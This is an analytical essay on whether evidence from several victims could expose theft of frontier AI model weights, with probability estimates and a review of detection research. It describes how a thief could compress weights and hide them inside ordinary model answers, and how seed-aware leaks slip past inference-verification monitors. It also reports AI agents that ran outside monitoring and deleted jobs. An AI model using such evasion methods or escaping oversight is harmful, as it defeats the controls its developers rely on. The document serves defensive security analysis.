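# Whether attacks on a few frontier AI labs leave enough shared evidence to reveal the theft of model weights

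## How comparing victims exposes an intruder, and why weight theft is a hard case

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI models. A model's weights are a very large file of numbers, set during training, that hold what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Former US security officials warn that foreign states could steal them, and the lab might never notice. In other kinds of espionage, another victim of the same intruder has often seen something that helped investigators. Whether such help would come in a theft of weights depends on how the comparison between victims works and on the kind of attacker.

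### What a thief gains, and what the lab still has

The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. A thief with the weights avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and years of engineering. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and computing power to run it. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and in 2024 the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

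The thief also escapes supervision. Labs let customers use a closed model only through a controlled interface, where staff can refuse a request or shut an account. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, contrasts closed models with open ones, whose weights anyone may download and then run, train further or inspect. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can also run, train or inspect the model without the lab's control.

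A rival can also imitate a model without access to its weights. In a distillation campaign, the rival sends the model many questions through its ordinary interface and trains another model on the answers. In a passage that appears in Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, Anthropic described one such case as a covert effort to "extract a model's capabilities and replicate them in another model". RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 attack routes because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. But the distiller never obtains the weights, and all the questions pass through systems that the lab runs and can watch. Evidence of distillation is therefore not evidence that the weights were stolen.

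Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so the model keeps serving customers and nobody notices anything missing. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), drawing on the company's own document, describes an accident in which AI agents running outside the company's monitoring on a sensitive computing cluster deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out about the agents because of the deletion. If the agents had read files instead, there would have been no missing jobs to alert staff.

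A lab can learn of a theft only from indirect traces, such as an account that opened the weight files without reason, a rise in outgoing traffic, or a program on a server that no employee installed. RAND put frontier models in the range of terabytes and thought that this size made copying easier to monitor. Copying a hypothetical two-terabyte model over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, and a watchful lab may well notice it. At a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes eighteen and a half days, and the traffic is much harder to pick out from everything else that leaves a large company. Limits on outgoing bandwidth, which Anthropic lists among its controls, push a thief towards slower copying. That lengthens the dwell time, the interval between an attacker's entry and its discovery, and so gives other victims longer to notice something. Dwell time can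 be very long even without such limits. RAND observed that most advanced persistent threats, well-resourced groups that remain inside a network, go on for years before anyone discovers them.

### From one alert to a second victim

Cross-victim correlation means comparing traces from several targets, finding that one actor left them, and then searching for that actor elsewhere. Suppose an intruder has entered two companies, a chip designer called Alder and an AI lab called Birch, and neither knows it.

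1. Alder notices something. An engineer wonders why a colleague's laptop contacts an unfamiliar web domain every night at three.
2. Alder keeps a trace. Its investigators save the program responsible and compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that identical files share. They note the domain as well. Concrete traces of this kind are indicators. The investigators also write down how the intruder worked: a message from a false recruiter, nine quiet days, then nothing but the administrators' own tools. Such habits are tradecraft, and they change more slowly than indicators. If Alder had simply wiped the laptop, the chain would have ended here.
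3. Alder passes the trace on, to a government agency, a security firm or other companies directly.
4. Birch searches its own records for the domain, the hash and the pattern of behaviour.
5. The search finds the same actor. One of Birch's servers contacted the domain on four nights in March, and the program is still on it.

Birch never had an alert of its own. To find the intruder, it needed only its stored records and Alder's message. The method is useful because an intruder skilled enough to stay hidden at Birch has to stay hidden at Alder too.

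All five steps have to work, though, and each can fail for ordinary reasons, such as missing records. The same commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a setting that, from May 2025 to April 2026, switched off certain safety filters for the company's feedback contractors, along with the log of what those filters would have caught. That gap concerned misuse of the models rather than intrusion, but a search like Birch's also fails if there is no log for the relevant months. A match can also be misleading, because unrelated customers of one hosting company may share a network address. Birch's analysts would therefore want the hash or the nine quiet days to match as well before they blamed Alder's intruder. The match probability is the chance that a trace kept by one target corresponds to something findable at another target of the same actor.

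A company that finds traces of an attack can choose whether to share them. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of hostile uses of its Claude models, Anthropic reports that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which it judges for itself. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Someone had detected those attacks, since the experts knew of them, but a lab relying on published indicators would miss them all. It might catch some if a government privately shared an indicator such as a domain name.

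### Many victims, and tools used again

The method works best when an attacker has many similar victims. If one of thirty targeted organisations finds a trace of the intruder, through luck or diligence, the other twenty-nine can search for it too. The victims need to be similar because a trace from one system may not appear on a different kind of system. For example, the hash of a program written for office laptops is of little use on a training cluster that runs different software.

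States run campaigns on that scale. Just Security describes a group, GTG-1002, that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. CyberScoop reports a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than twenty organisations. Both cases are better evidence of the scale of state campaigns than of the value of comparing victims, because the attackers used Anthropic's models and the company could see the activity on its own service.

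Comparison also depends on attackers reusing their tools, which they have good reason to do because tools are expensive to build. RAND pointed out that states routinely develop capabilities and keep them for repeated use, so one more attack costs them far less than the first. But disguising an old tool is becoming easy. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026), Anthropic linked a group resembling Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, to an AI-powered system that detected when security software had caught its malware and rewrote the code until it passed again. Every rewrite produces a new hash, so the fingerprint from Alder would match nothing at Birch. The domain might still match, and the attackers' habits probably would.

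Frontier labs may fail on both counts. A robbed lab has perhaps four close peers to learn from, and they may have nothing to report, because the labs' models are roughly equivalent and a state that wants one can steal from a single lab and leave the rest alone. The weights are also valuable enough to justify tools, infrastructure and methods that the attacker makes for one victim and does not use on others. RAND's top class of attacker fits this case closely. It covers operations that even the most advanced states mount infrequently, with dedicated teams that can tailor research and operations to each target.

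This argument is strong but probably claims too much. The same RAND study that describes tailored operations also describes capabilities kept for repeated use. A team can design its approach around one lab's staff and network and still install a remote-control program that it has already used against a ministry or a telephone company. The useful comparison is then with that earlier victim, and the small number of labs matters less. The attacker may also try to get in through people and organisations outside the labs, such as researchers, contractors, recruiters and cloud providers. An attacker who tries dozens of these again leaves many similar victims to compare.

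### Activity, entry and theft

News of hacking at AI companies often conflates three findings that need different evidence. The first is that an actor is active, meaning it is attacking somebody or preparing to. The second is that the actor entered a given lab. The third is that weights left that lab, and only this finding amounts to weight theft.

An attacker's activity may not lead to entry, let alone theft. GTG-1002 went after about thirty targets and achieved what Anthropic called "a handful of successful intrusions", so it apparently never got into most of them. Even an attacker who gains access to a model may not obtain its weights. According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which remained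 accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the hole on the day it learned of it and reported that nobody had accessed any weights. The contractors could query the model, as a paying customer could, but had no copy of it. Their access ran through the vendors' environment, so it barely counts as entry.

In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) treats the unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not harm follows. A lab can report such an incident only if someone has established that it happened. Evidence from other victims can do much to show that an attacker was active and, together with a matching program on the lab's own server, can show that the attacker got in. The decisive evidence of theft is normally in the lab's own records of who read the weight files and how much data went out. Another victim's evidence then mainly gives the lab a reason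 to check those records and a range of dates to search. With some luck, investigators working for another victim might also find more direct evidence of theft, the lab's weights on the server where the attacker stored stolen data.

### How strong an attacker the labs can stop

RAND grades how well a lab protects its weights on five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker the lab can withstand. To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, defined five classes of attacker by resources and skill, and had experts rate how feasible each of 38 attack routes was for each class. It places a defence against a route at the lowest level whose corresponding attacker could manage that route. An average technology company, with only the protections that everyone has, is at SL1. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives RAND's wording for the upper levels. A system at SL3 can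 likely thwart "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", and one at SL4 can likely thwart "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". One could plausibly claim that a system at SL5 thwarts most of those institutions' top-priority operations. A state's custom-made theft of frontier weights is a top-priority operation.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. The Reuters account in Daily Sabah attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Some months earlier, *Closing the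 AI Security Gap* had put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

Anthropic apparently disputed the description of the assessments because RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). That article comes from a small news site and deserves some caution, and none of these accounts includes a reply from OpenAI. The objection is fair against any precise grade, but it changes little about the larger point, which Anthropic concedes. In its August report, Anthropic places two kinds of attacker outside the scope of its protections: sophisticated insiders, and states that combine multiple zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's makers. It adds that no frontier developer meets that bar. Since RAND's SL3 includes insider threats, the exclusion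 of sophisticated insiders may be part of what "just below" refers to.

A security level describes which attackers a lab can probably stop, but not how often the lab would notice an attacker it failed to stop. Traces from other victims would have to reveal the intrusions that the lab misses.

The labs are also still changing their defences. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal, and is gradually replacing outside software components with its own. Both measures should keep more intruders out, but they probably also make any successful intrusion more specific to Anthropic, because an attacker who has to break software that only one company runs will leave traces that no other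 company will find in its own systems.

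## Estimating the chance that other targets reveal the theft

Suppose a state has copied the weights of one lab's model without the lab noticing. Other organisations that the state targeted may hold evidence that would reveal the theft. The chance that the theft is revealed this way depends on five probabilities, three for each of the other targets and two for the robbed lab.

For each other target:

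- *d* is the chance that the target notices the intruder and keeps a trace, as Alder did.
- *q* is the match probability, the chance that the trace matches something at the robbed lab.
- *s* is the chance that the trace then reaches the robbed lab, directly or through a government agency or security firm.

For the robbed lab:

- *r* is the chance that it still has the records for the right months and searches them.
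- *e* is the chance that the search shows that weights left, and not only that somebody got in.

A target helps only if it keeps a trace, the trace matches and somebody passes it on. Its chance of supplying a useful trace is therefore d × q × s, and its chance of failing to supply one is 1 − d·q·s. If the targets succeed or fail independently of one another, multiplying these failure chances together gives the chance that all of them fail. One minus that product is the chance that at least one useful trace arrives. The lab's own two steps then multiply it:

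chance of discovery = r × e × [1 − product of (1 − d·q·s) over all other targets]

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so *s* is the chance that a target shares a trace it has kept. The estimate also assumes that the theft happened and that the lab missed it, so it doesn't measure how likely a theft is.

### Four labs, two hundred outsiders and a mass campaign

The following cases use illustrative round numbers, not measurements from any lab, to show how the result changes with the inputs. The last column gives the part of the formula in square brackets, before applying *r* and *e*.

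| Other targets | d | q | s | Useful trace from one target | At least one useful trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 other labs | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| 200 surrounding targets | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 18.1% |
| Both groups together | as above | as above | as above | as above | 21.4% |
| 1,000 victims of a mass campaign | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 | nearly 100% |

The other labs have security teams and some reason to talk to one another, so they get fairly generous values for *d* and *s*. But there are only four of them, and the chance that none supplies a useful trace is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%. Each surrounding target, meaning a person or organisation outside the labs, is a tenth as likely as a lab to supply one. A freelance researcher who opens a malicious file, for example, will probably never know it, and if she does find out, she may not know whom to tell. But there are fifty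 times as many surrounding targets as labs, so together they contribute far more.

With both groups, the lab has a 21.4% chance of receiving a useful trace. If it then has a 50% chance of holding and searching the right records, and a 50% chance of showing that weights left, its chance of discovering the theft is 5.3%.

The mass campaign has a much higher match probability because its attacker has the most to gain from reusing tools. *Compare Before You Buy*, a study of the indicator feeds that security companies sell, describes attackers who send the same phishing email to tens of thousands of targets and reuse as much as they can between campaigns. With a thousand victims, a useful trace is practically certain to arrive, so discovery depends only on the lab's own two steps. With *r* and *e* both at 0.5, the chance of discovery is 25%, and another thousand victims would add almost nothing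 to it.

### One decision covers the whole campaign

The 21.4% figure assumes independence, which is a poor assumption for *q* because the attacker's planners decide for the operation as a whole whether to build new tools and rent new servers for a theft. If they build everything new for the robbed lab, no trace from any other target will match anything there, but if they reuse the team's existing tools and servers, nearly every trace may match.

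If one campaign in ten reuses everything and the other nine reuse nothing, the average match probability is still 0.1. In the campaign that reuses everything, *q* is 1, so each lab has a 0.1 chance of supplying a useful trace and each surrounding target has a 0.01 chance. The chance of at least one useful trace is therefore 91.2% in that campaign and zero in the other nine. The average across all ten is 9.1%, less than half of the 21.4% calculated by assuming independence.

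Both versions produce an average of 0.24 useful traces per campaign. If the attacker decides separately for each target, the traces are spread across many campaigns, and most are the first the lab has seen of the intruder. If the attacker makes one decision for all targets, one campaign in ten is careless and yields 2.4 useful traces on average, while the other nine yield none. The lab gains little from a second or third trace of an intruder it already knows about.

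More victims can push the 91.2% towards 100% and the overall result towards 10%. The overall result can't exceed 10%, however many victims there are, because it is limited by the share of campaigns that reuse their tools. The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the chance that a useful trace arrives, again before accounting for *r* and *e*.

| Assumption | Targets independent | One decision per campaign |
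|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 21.4% | 9.1% |
| No other labs at all | 18.1% | 8.7% |
| Eight other labs instead of four | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Twice as many labs and surrounding targets | 38.2% | 9.9% |
| Every target twice as likely to notice | 38.2% | 9.9% |
| Twice as much reuse | 38.2% | 18.2% |

The small number of frontier labs hardly affects the result in the right-hand column, although it looked like the main obstacle to comparing victims. Removing all the other labs from the comparison lowers the result by less than half a percentage point, and doubling their number raises it by about a third of a point. Doubling the rate of reuse, from one campaign in ten to two in ten, doubles the result. Finding out how often states reuse tools in their most important operations would therefore improve the estimate more than counting the organisations that might share traces.

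In the starting case, *r* and *e* are both 0.5 and the chance of discovery is 2.3%. Doubling either input also doubles that chance, but neither can more than double. The share of campaigns that reuse their tools could in principle rise tenfold, so it could change the result the most. Defenders have little control over that share, but the lab controls *r* almost entirely, by keeping its logs and searching them when a trace arrives.

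Assuming that attackers reuse either everything or nothing exaggerates a little, because careful attackers sometimes slip. If the nine careful campaigns each have a match probability of 0.01 instead of zero, the chance in the starting case rises from 9.1% to 11.3%, and adding victims again raises it, though slowly. Real campaigns also vary from victim to victim. The security company Trend Micro, in *The Significance of the Nitro Attacks*, describes a targeted campaign as a series of failed and successful attempts over time, in which the attacker's prior knowledge of a victim affects how specific an attack is. An early attempt on a contractor may therefore use ordinary tools. Traces of these tools help the robbed lab only if the attacker also used some of them inside the lab. Otherwise, traces from two hundred other victims could all match each other without matching anything at the lab.

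Other inputs besides the match probability can also fail for every target at once. If all traces pass through one government agency, and the agency classifies the whole case half the time, the chance that they reveal the theft cannot exceed one half, however many targets report. An attacker who has tested a tool against a popular security product can also escape notice at every target that relies on that product. Shared failure is less of a concern for the mass campaign, because an attacker can hardly make separate tools for a thousand victims. Its *q* of 0.8 therefore more plausibly describes differences between victims, such as which software they run, than the share of campaigns that reuse everything. If it did describe that share, the campaign's near-certain result would fall to 80%.

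### What researchers have measured

Most direct measurements of overlap between victims come from ordinary internet attacks. *Collaborating Against Common Enemies* (Katti, Krishnamurthy and Katabi, 2005) used logs covering one to three months in 2004 and early 2005 from 1,700 intrusion detection systems, devices that watch a network's traffic and raise an alert when something resembles an attack. Forty of them protected customers of one large internet provider, three were at universities, and the other 1,657 belonged to organisations that shared their logs through a repository called DSHIELD. The paper treated two attacks as correlated if they came from the same internet address and, usually, started within ten minutes of each other. Adding the alert type or the attacked port to this definition changed the results very little.

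About 20% of the attacking addresses that a system detected also appeared at another system, and these shared attackers caused 40% of all alerts. On average, a shared attacker appeared at ten networks. Each system shared many attacks with a group of about four to six others and almost none with the rest. Two systems counted as correlated if they had more than 10% of their attacks in common, and some had up to 57% in common. The groups changed very little over a month.

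The researchers then tested which partners were useful. They divided a month of logs in half, used the first fifteen days to find each system's group, and replayed the second fifteen to see which attackers each arrangement would catch. A system blacklisted an address after 1,000 suspicious packets in a day, and queried its partners about the address after 50. If the partners' combined count passed 1,000, the address was also blacklisted. The table gives the percentage of shared attackers that each arrangement missed, compared with cooperation among all 1,700 systems, and the reduction in alerts staff would have to read.

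| Arrangement | Shared attackers missed | Reduction in alerts |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 38.65% | 35.48% |
| Random partners, same number as in the group | 36.69% | 37.77% |
| The system's own group | 5.02% | 73.44% |
| All 1,700 systems | 0% | 80.56% |

Randomly chosen partners were nearly useless, while a few well-chosen ones did almost as well as all partners together. In the estimate, *q* depends on the pair of victims. An average over all pairs hides this variation, because *q* can be near zero for most pairs and substantial for a few.

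As far as Katti and colleagues could tell, the groups did not follow industries, so the frontier AI labs may not form a group even though there are about four to six of them. Where the researchers had full details of the attacks, nearly every group centred on one kind of attack, such as attacks on mail servers or on a particular web server. Victims seemed to be grouped by similar software rather than by neighbouring internet addresses. The researchers called this evidence inconclusive because, for most networks, they knew neither the software nor the business behind it. If espionage follows the same pattern, a lab's best partner for sharing evidence may be a company outside AI that runs the same remote-access software, rather than another lab that has built its own.

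The study measured mass internet attacks, so its numbers are much weaker evidence about state espionage. An intruder who sends a few careful messages to one employee would never reach 50 suspicious packets a day, let alone 1,000. More than three quarters of the shared attackers moved on to the next network within ten minutes, whereas a state may wait months between targets or use a different address for each. The researchers also warned that their results described the internet of 2004 and 2005. The 20% and 40% figures do not carry over, but the finding about choosing partners probably does, since it depends only on attackers having reasons for their choice of victims.

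Evidence suggests that analysts can link separate espionage attacks. In *Industrial Espionage and Targeted Attacks*, Thonnard, Bilge and colleagues (2012) analysed a large collection of targeted attacks that the security company Symantec identified in 2011, and grouped some of them into campaigns that were quite likely the work of the same individuals. Most of the attacks used fairly simple malware and relied on deceiving the recipient. But at least eight campaigns began about two weeks before the flaw they exploited became public, so they probably used zero-days. This suggests that attackers can use a zero-day and still leave enough in common between victims for analysts to connect them. However, the collection includes only attacks that Symantec detected, so it would omit a bespoke operation that nobody noticed. The study shows that some espionage campaigns reuse elements across attacks,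 but it doesn't estimate how many do.

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) reports a lower figure. It compares the indicators that two leading sellers of threat intelligence had for 22 attackers both companies claimed to follow. Only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both collections, depending on the type, even though the comparison allowed an indicator to stay valid for 360 days. When an indicator did appear in both, the second company had it about a month after the first, on average.

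This small overlap could mean that the attackers used different servers and files against different victims, which would be a low *q*. It could also mean that each company saw only a small part of what an attacker did, which is closer to a low *d*. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either would leave the robbed lab with fewer useful traces. The comparison also covered only addresses, domains and file hashes. Analysts who compared the attackers' habits might have found more in common, but also more false matches.

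### Old traces and old records

A trace usually arrives late, so the lab's records have to go back far enough to match it. Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) measured this delay for indicators of compromise (IOCs) in *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*. They had access to a year of stored traffic metadata from several government networks, which included addresses, domains and file hashes but not content. A partner organisation searched the metadata for indicators from two leading commercial sellers. The researchers could then see when attackers had been using each address or file, up to 150 days before and after the seller published it.

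Of the indicators that turned up, 81% pointed to resources that attackers had apparently stopped using by the time customers received the indicator. For one of the two sellers, activity peaked about 30 days before the seller published the indicators. An alarm that checks only new traffic for these indicators would therefore miss most of what they could reveal.

The result is more encouraging for discovering a past theft. The study found its matches by searching old records, as a robbed lab would after receiving a trace. The lab can find a match even if the attacker is no longer active, as long as it has kept its logs. If it deletes network records after 30 days, it could be unable in June to find a perfect match that was on its server in March. That would be an avoidable failure of *r*, because metadata of this kind takes up far less space than the traffic itself. Government networks attract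 espionage, so the findings are closer to the labs' situation than those of 2005, although they provide little evidence about attackers whose indicators no company ever sold.

### Why proof of theft is a separate hurdle

A matching program on a server proves that attackers got in but not that they stole the weights, and having more victims doesn't change that. Even if a thousand organisations sent the lab perfect traces and the lab searched everything, the chance of discovering the theft would still be only *e*.

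Compression removes part of the advantage that the size of the weights gives a watchful lab. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled an attacker who already controls a server that answers customers' questions. The lab inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers and sends them to accounts that he has set up himself. The number of days he needs is

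T = (M × c) / (E × N × h)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction that remains after compression, E the number of bits each account receives per day, N the number of accounts and h the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. (The paper writes h as *s*, which has another meaning here.) If the lab has a fixed chance p of catching him each day, he finishes undetected with a chance of (1 − p)^T.

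The paper's inputs describe a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters, or 28.8 trillion bits. The attacker has at most 200,000 accounts. Each receives ten pages of text a day, and at most a tenth of that text can carry hidden data. At those limits he moves 4.8 billion bits a day, so stealing the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days, more than sixteen years. Compressing the weights to one thirty-second of their size cuts this to 188 days. If the lab has a 0.1% chance of catching him each day, compression raises his chance of finishing from about 0.2% to 83%. If every account also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than four with it.

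A search of the lab's records after such a theft might find nothing unusual in the traffic: two hundred thousand customers received answers of normal length, and no data went to a strange destination. The value of *e* would then be very low even though the lab had found the intruder's program. Copying the files directly from storage leaves a clearer trace, but compression shrinks that trace too. The two-terabyte model that took eighteen and a half days to copy over a slow connection would take about 28 hours after sixteenfold compression.

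There is good evidence that small models can be compressed sixteenfold, but little evidence for large ones. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per parameter, then briefly trained it to repair the damage. They call this sixteenfold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits the score fell to 48.4%, so a model of this size would lose a noticeable part of its ability at the factor of 32 used in the worked example. Larger models seemed easier to compress. The weights of Llama-3-70B stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per parameter, but the researchers did not fully test how well the compressed model worked.

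The model of the theft also leaves out some things that would help a lab detect it. In the model, the daily chance of detection stays the same however hard the attacker works, and compressing the weights on the lab's own machines adds no risk of detection. A server that spends hours on work no customer requested may leave a record, though an attacker could do the work in small pieces.

A lab can also check the model's answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value, the seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore recompute each token. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed doing this on a separate, trusted server. If an attacker hides data by changing tokens, the answers will differ from the recomputed ones. Tiny numerical variations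 cause some differences even on uncompromised servers, but an attacker can hide among these only by sending much less data. For a one-terabyte model and about one terabyte of outgoing data per day, Rinberg and colleagues estimated that the check would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200 days.

Very slow leaks can still escape detection. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, provided that ordinary traffic stays like the calibration traffic. An attacker who did not know the seed triggered the alarm within 6 to 14 answers in the median run, depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed could change a token only where two candidates were almost tied, but on one of the four models tested,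 this attacker sent about 0.03 bits per token over 250 answers without triggering the alarm.

At that rate, a thief could steal a password, but stealing weights would be very slow. With the 200,000 accounts and ten pages a day from the compression model, it would take roughly sixty years to steal a GPT-4-sized model compressed to one thirty-second of its size. Accounts that run coding agents can receive far more text, which would make the theft considerably faster. The monitor was tested only on open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so its performance on frontier systems is unknown.

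The value of *e* depends on whether a lab can run such a check after the fact. It probably can if it has stored the prompts, answers and seeds, and it could use a date from another victim to choose which weeks to recompute. Without those records, it can look for programs on its servers but cannot re-examine what the servers sent.

Proof may also come from a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that encodes when and where the lab made that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor, and they could still read it without error after training the model further. If the weights turned up on the attacker's storage server, the watermark could identify the machine they came from, even if the lab had deleted its logs. They did not test whether a thief who knows about the watermark can remove it.

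## Attacks on the labs themselves: what repeats and what is made for one victim

The estimate depended most on how often attackers reuse tools in their most important operations. No theft of frontier weights has been publicly documented, so the evidence on reuse has to come from related cases: rival companies that query the labs' models in bulk, espionage against other technology firms, one convicted insider and, since the summer of 2026, break-ins run largely by AI agents.

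### The public record on stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by some thirty governments, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Google's researchers had seen no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the state hacking groups and propaganda operations they track.

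Google is unusually well placed to say so because it runs a frontier lab and employs investigators who respond to break-ins at other companies. But the statement covers only groups that Google already tracks, which leaves out an employee who copies files and a new group that nobody has named yet. It is also unclear whether Google would count an intruder who had entered an office network and was still trying to reach the weights.

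The security company CrowdStrike attributed over 58% of state-sponsored intrusions at technology firms in the year to March 2026 to China-linked groups. This is decent evidence that these groups are active against the industry, but CrowdStrike named no victims, so it is no evidence that they entered a frontier lab or took anything from one. The figure is also a share, so it doesn't show how many intrusions there were.

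On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to five of the companies asking for their records. The companies do not appear to have published replies, and press accounts of lab security from early December describe weaknesses but do not report a theft. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. None of its five findings concerns stolen weights, but it dealt mostly with American companies' use of Chinese models and would not necessarily have found a theft. It also has a classified annex.

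### How little the silence proves

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model's weights, and a 20% chance that the public would know by now if it had. Out of 100 such situations, 30 involve a theft. Six of those thefts become known and 24 stay hidden. The other 70 situations involve no theft and are silent as well. Silence therefore occurs in 94 situations, of which 24 contain a theft:

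chance of theft, given silence = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 25.5%

So the absence of any reported theft should lower the estimate from 30% to about 26%. This result depends on the chance that a theft would become public, much more than people usually assume when they cite the public record.

| Chance that a theft would be public by now | Starting from 30% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
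| 5% | 28.9% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 25.5% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 17.6% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 7.9% | 2.2% |

Silence is reassuring only if a number near the bottom of the table is right. A theft becomes public only if someone notices it and someone who knows about it publishes. If the chance of noticing is 40% and half of noticed thefts become public, the result is the 20% used above. The share of noticed thefts that become public is probably well below half, given how many of the state attacks known to RAND's experts stayed secret.

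There is a decent argument that the US government would publicise a theft of weights if it knew of one. It has been open about its complaints against Chinese companies over American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of copying American models. A theft of weights would be a far more damaging accusation, so the administration would have a motive to publicise it. But an intelligence agency may know of a theft only because it has its own access to the thief's network, and it would lose that access by publishing. The argument also doesn't apply to thefts that nobody has noticed.

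Recent thefts have had less time to become public. If a theft has a 20% chance of eventually becoming public, but only half of that chance falls in the first year, hearing of no thefts from last year lowers the estimated chance that one occurred from 30% to only 27.8%. If traces from other victims were the only way to learn of a theft, the chance of discovery would be the 2.3% calculated earlier, and hearing of none would lower the estimate to only 29.5%, even if every discovery became public.

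### The same companies at several labs

Distillation campaigns are the clearest case of one actor attacking several labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which together had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

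That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a month or two. The prompts could look harmless too. In one example from Anthropic, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaigns stood out because variations on such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic in a synchronised pattern. Anthropic was in effect doing cross-victim correlation inside one company, comparing accounts instead of victims.

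Anthropic attributed the campaigns through network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, and "in some cases" through industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But it doesn't claim that a partner's warning led it to a campaign it had missed. From its own records, it traced metadata to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. So even here, where conditions for comparing victims are about as good as they get, other companies seem mainly to have confirmed what Anthropic already suspected.

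Other labs reported the same kind of activity. In written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Yusuf Mahmood cites a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before a user sees it. DeepSeek similarly prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. This similarity is weak evidence of a common actor, because any distiller would most like to copy a model's reasoning, and Google attributed the extraction attempts it saw to researchers and private companies around the world.

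The fullest account of the overlap is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory published in September. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from four families of models since at least late 2024. The table shows which families the agencies list for each company. A dash means they list none, though the company may still have targeted those models.

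| Company | Claude (Anthropic) | GPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Grok (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Moonshot AI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| MiniMax | yes | – | yes | – |
| Alibaba | yes | yes | – | – |
| StepFun | yes | yes | – | – |
| Z.AI | yes | yes | – | – |

All six companies appear at Anthropic and at least one other lab. If OpenAI had caught any of the five companies in its column, Anthropic would have had something to find.

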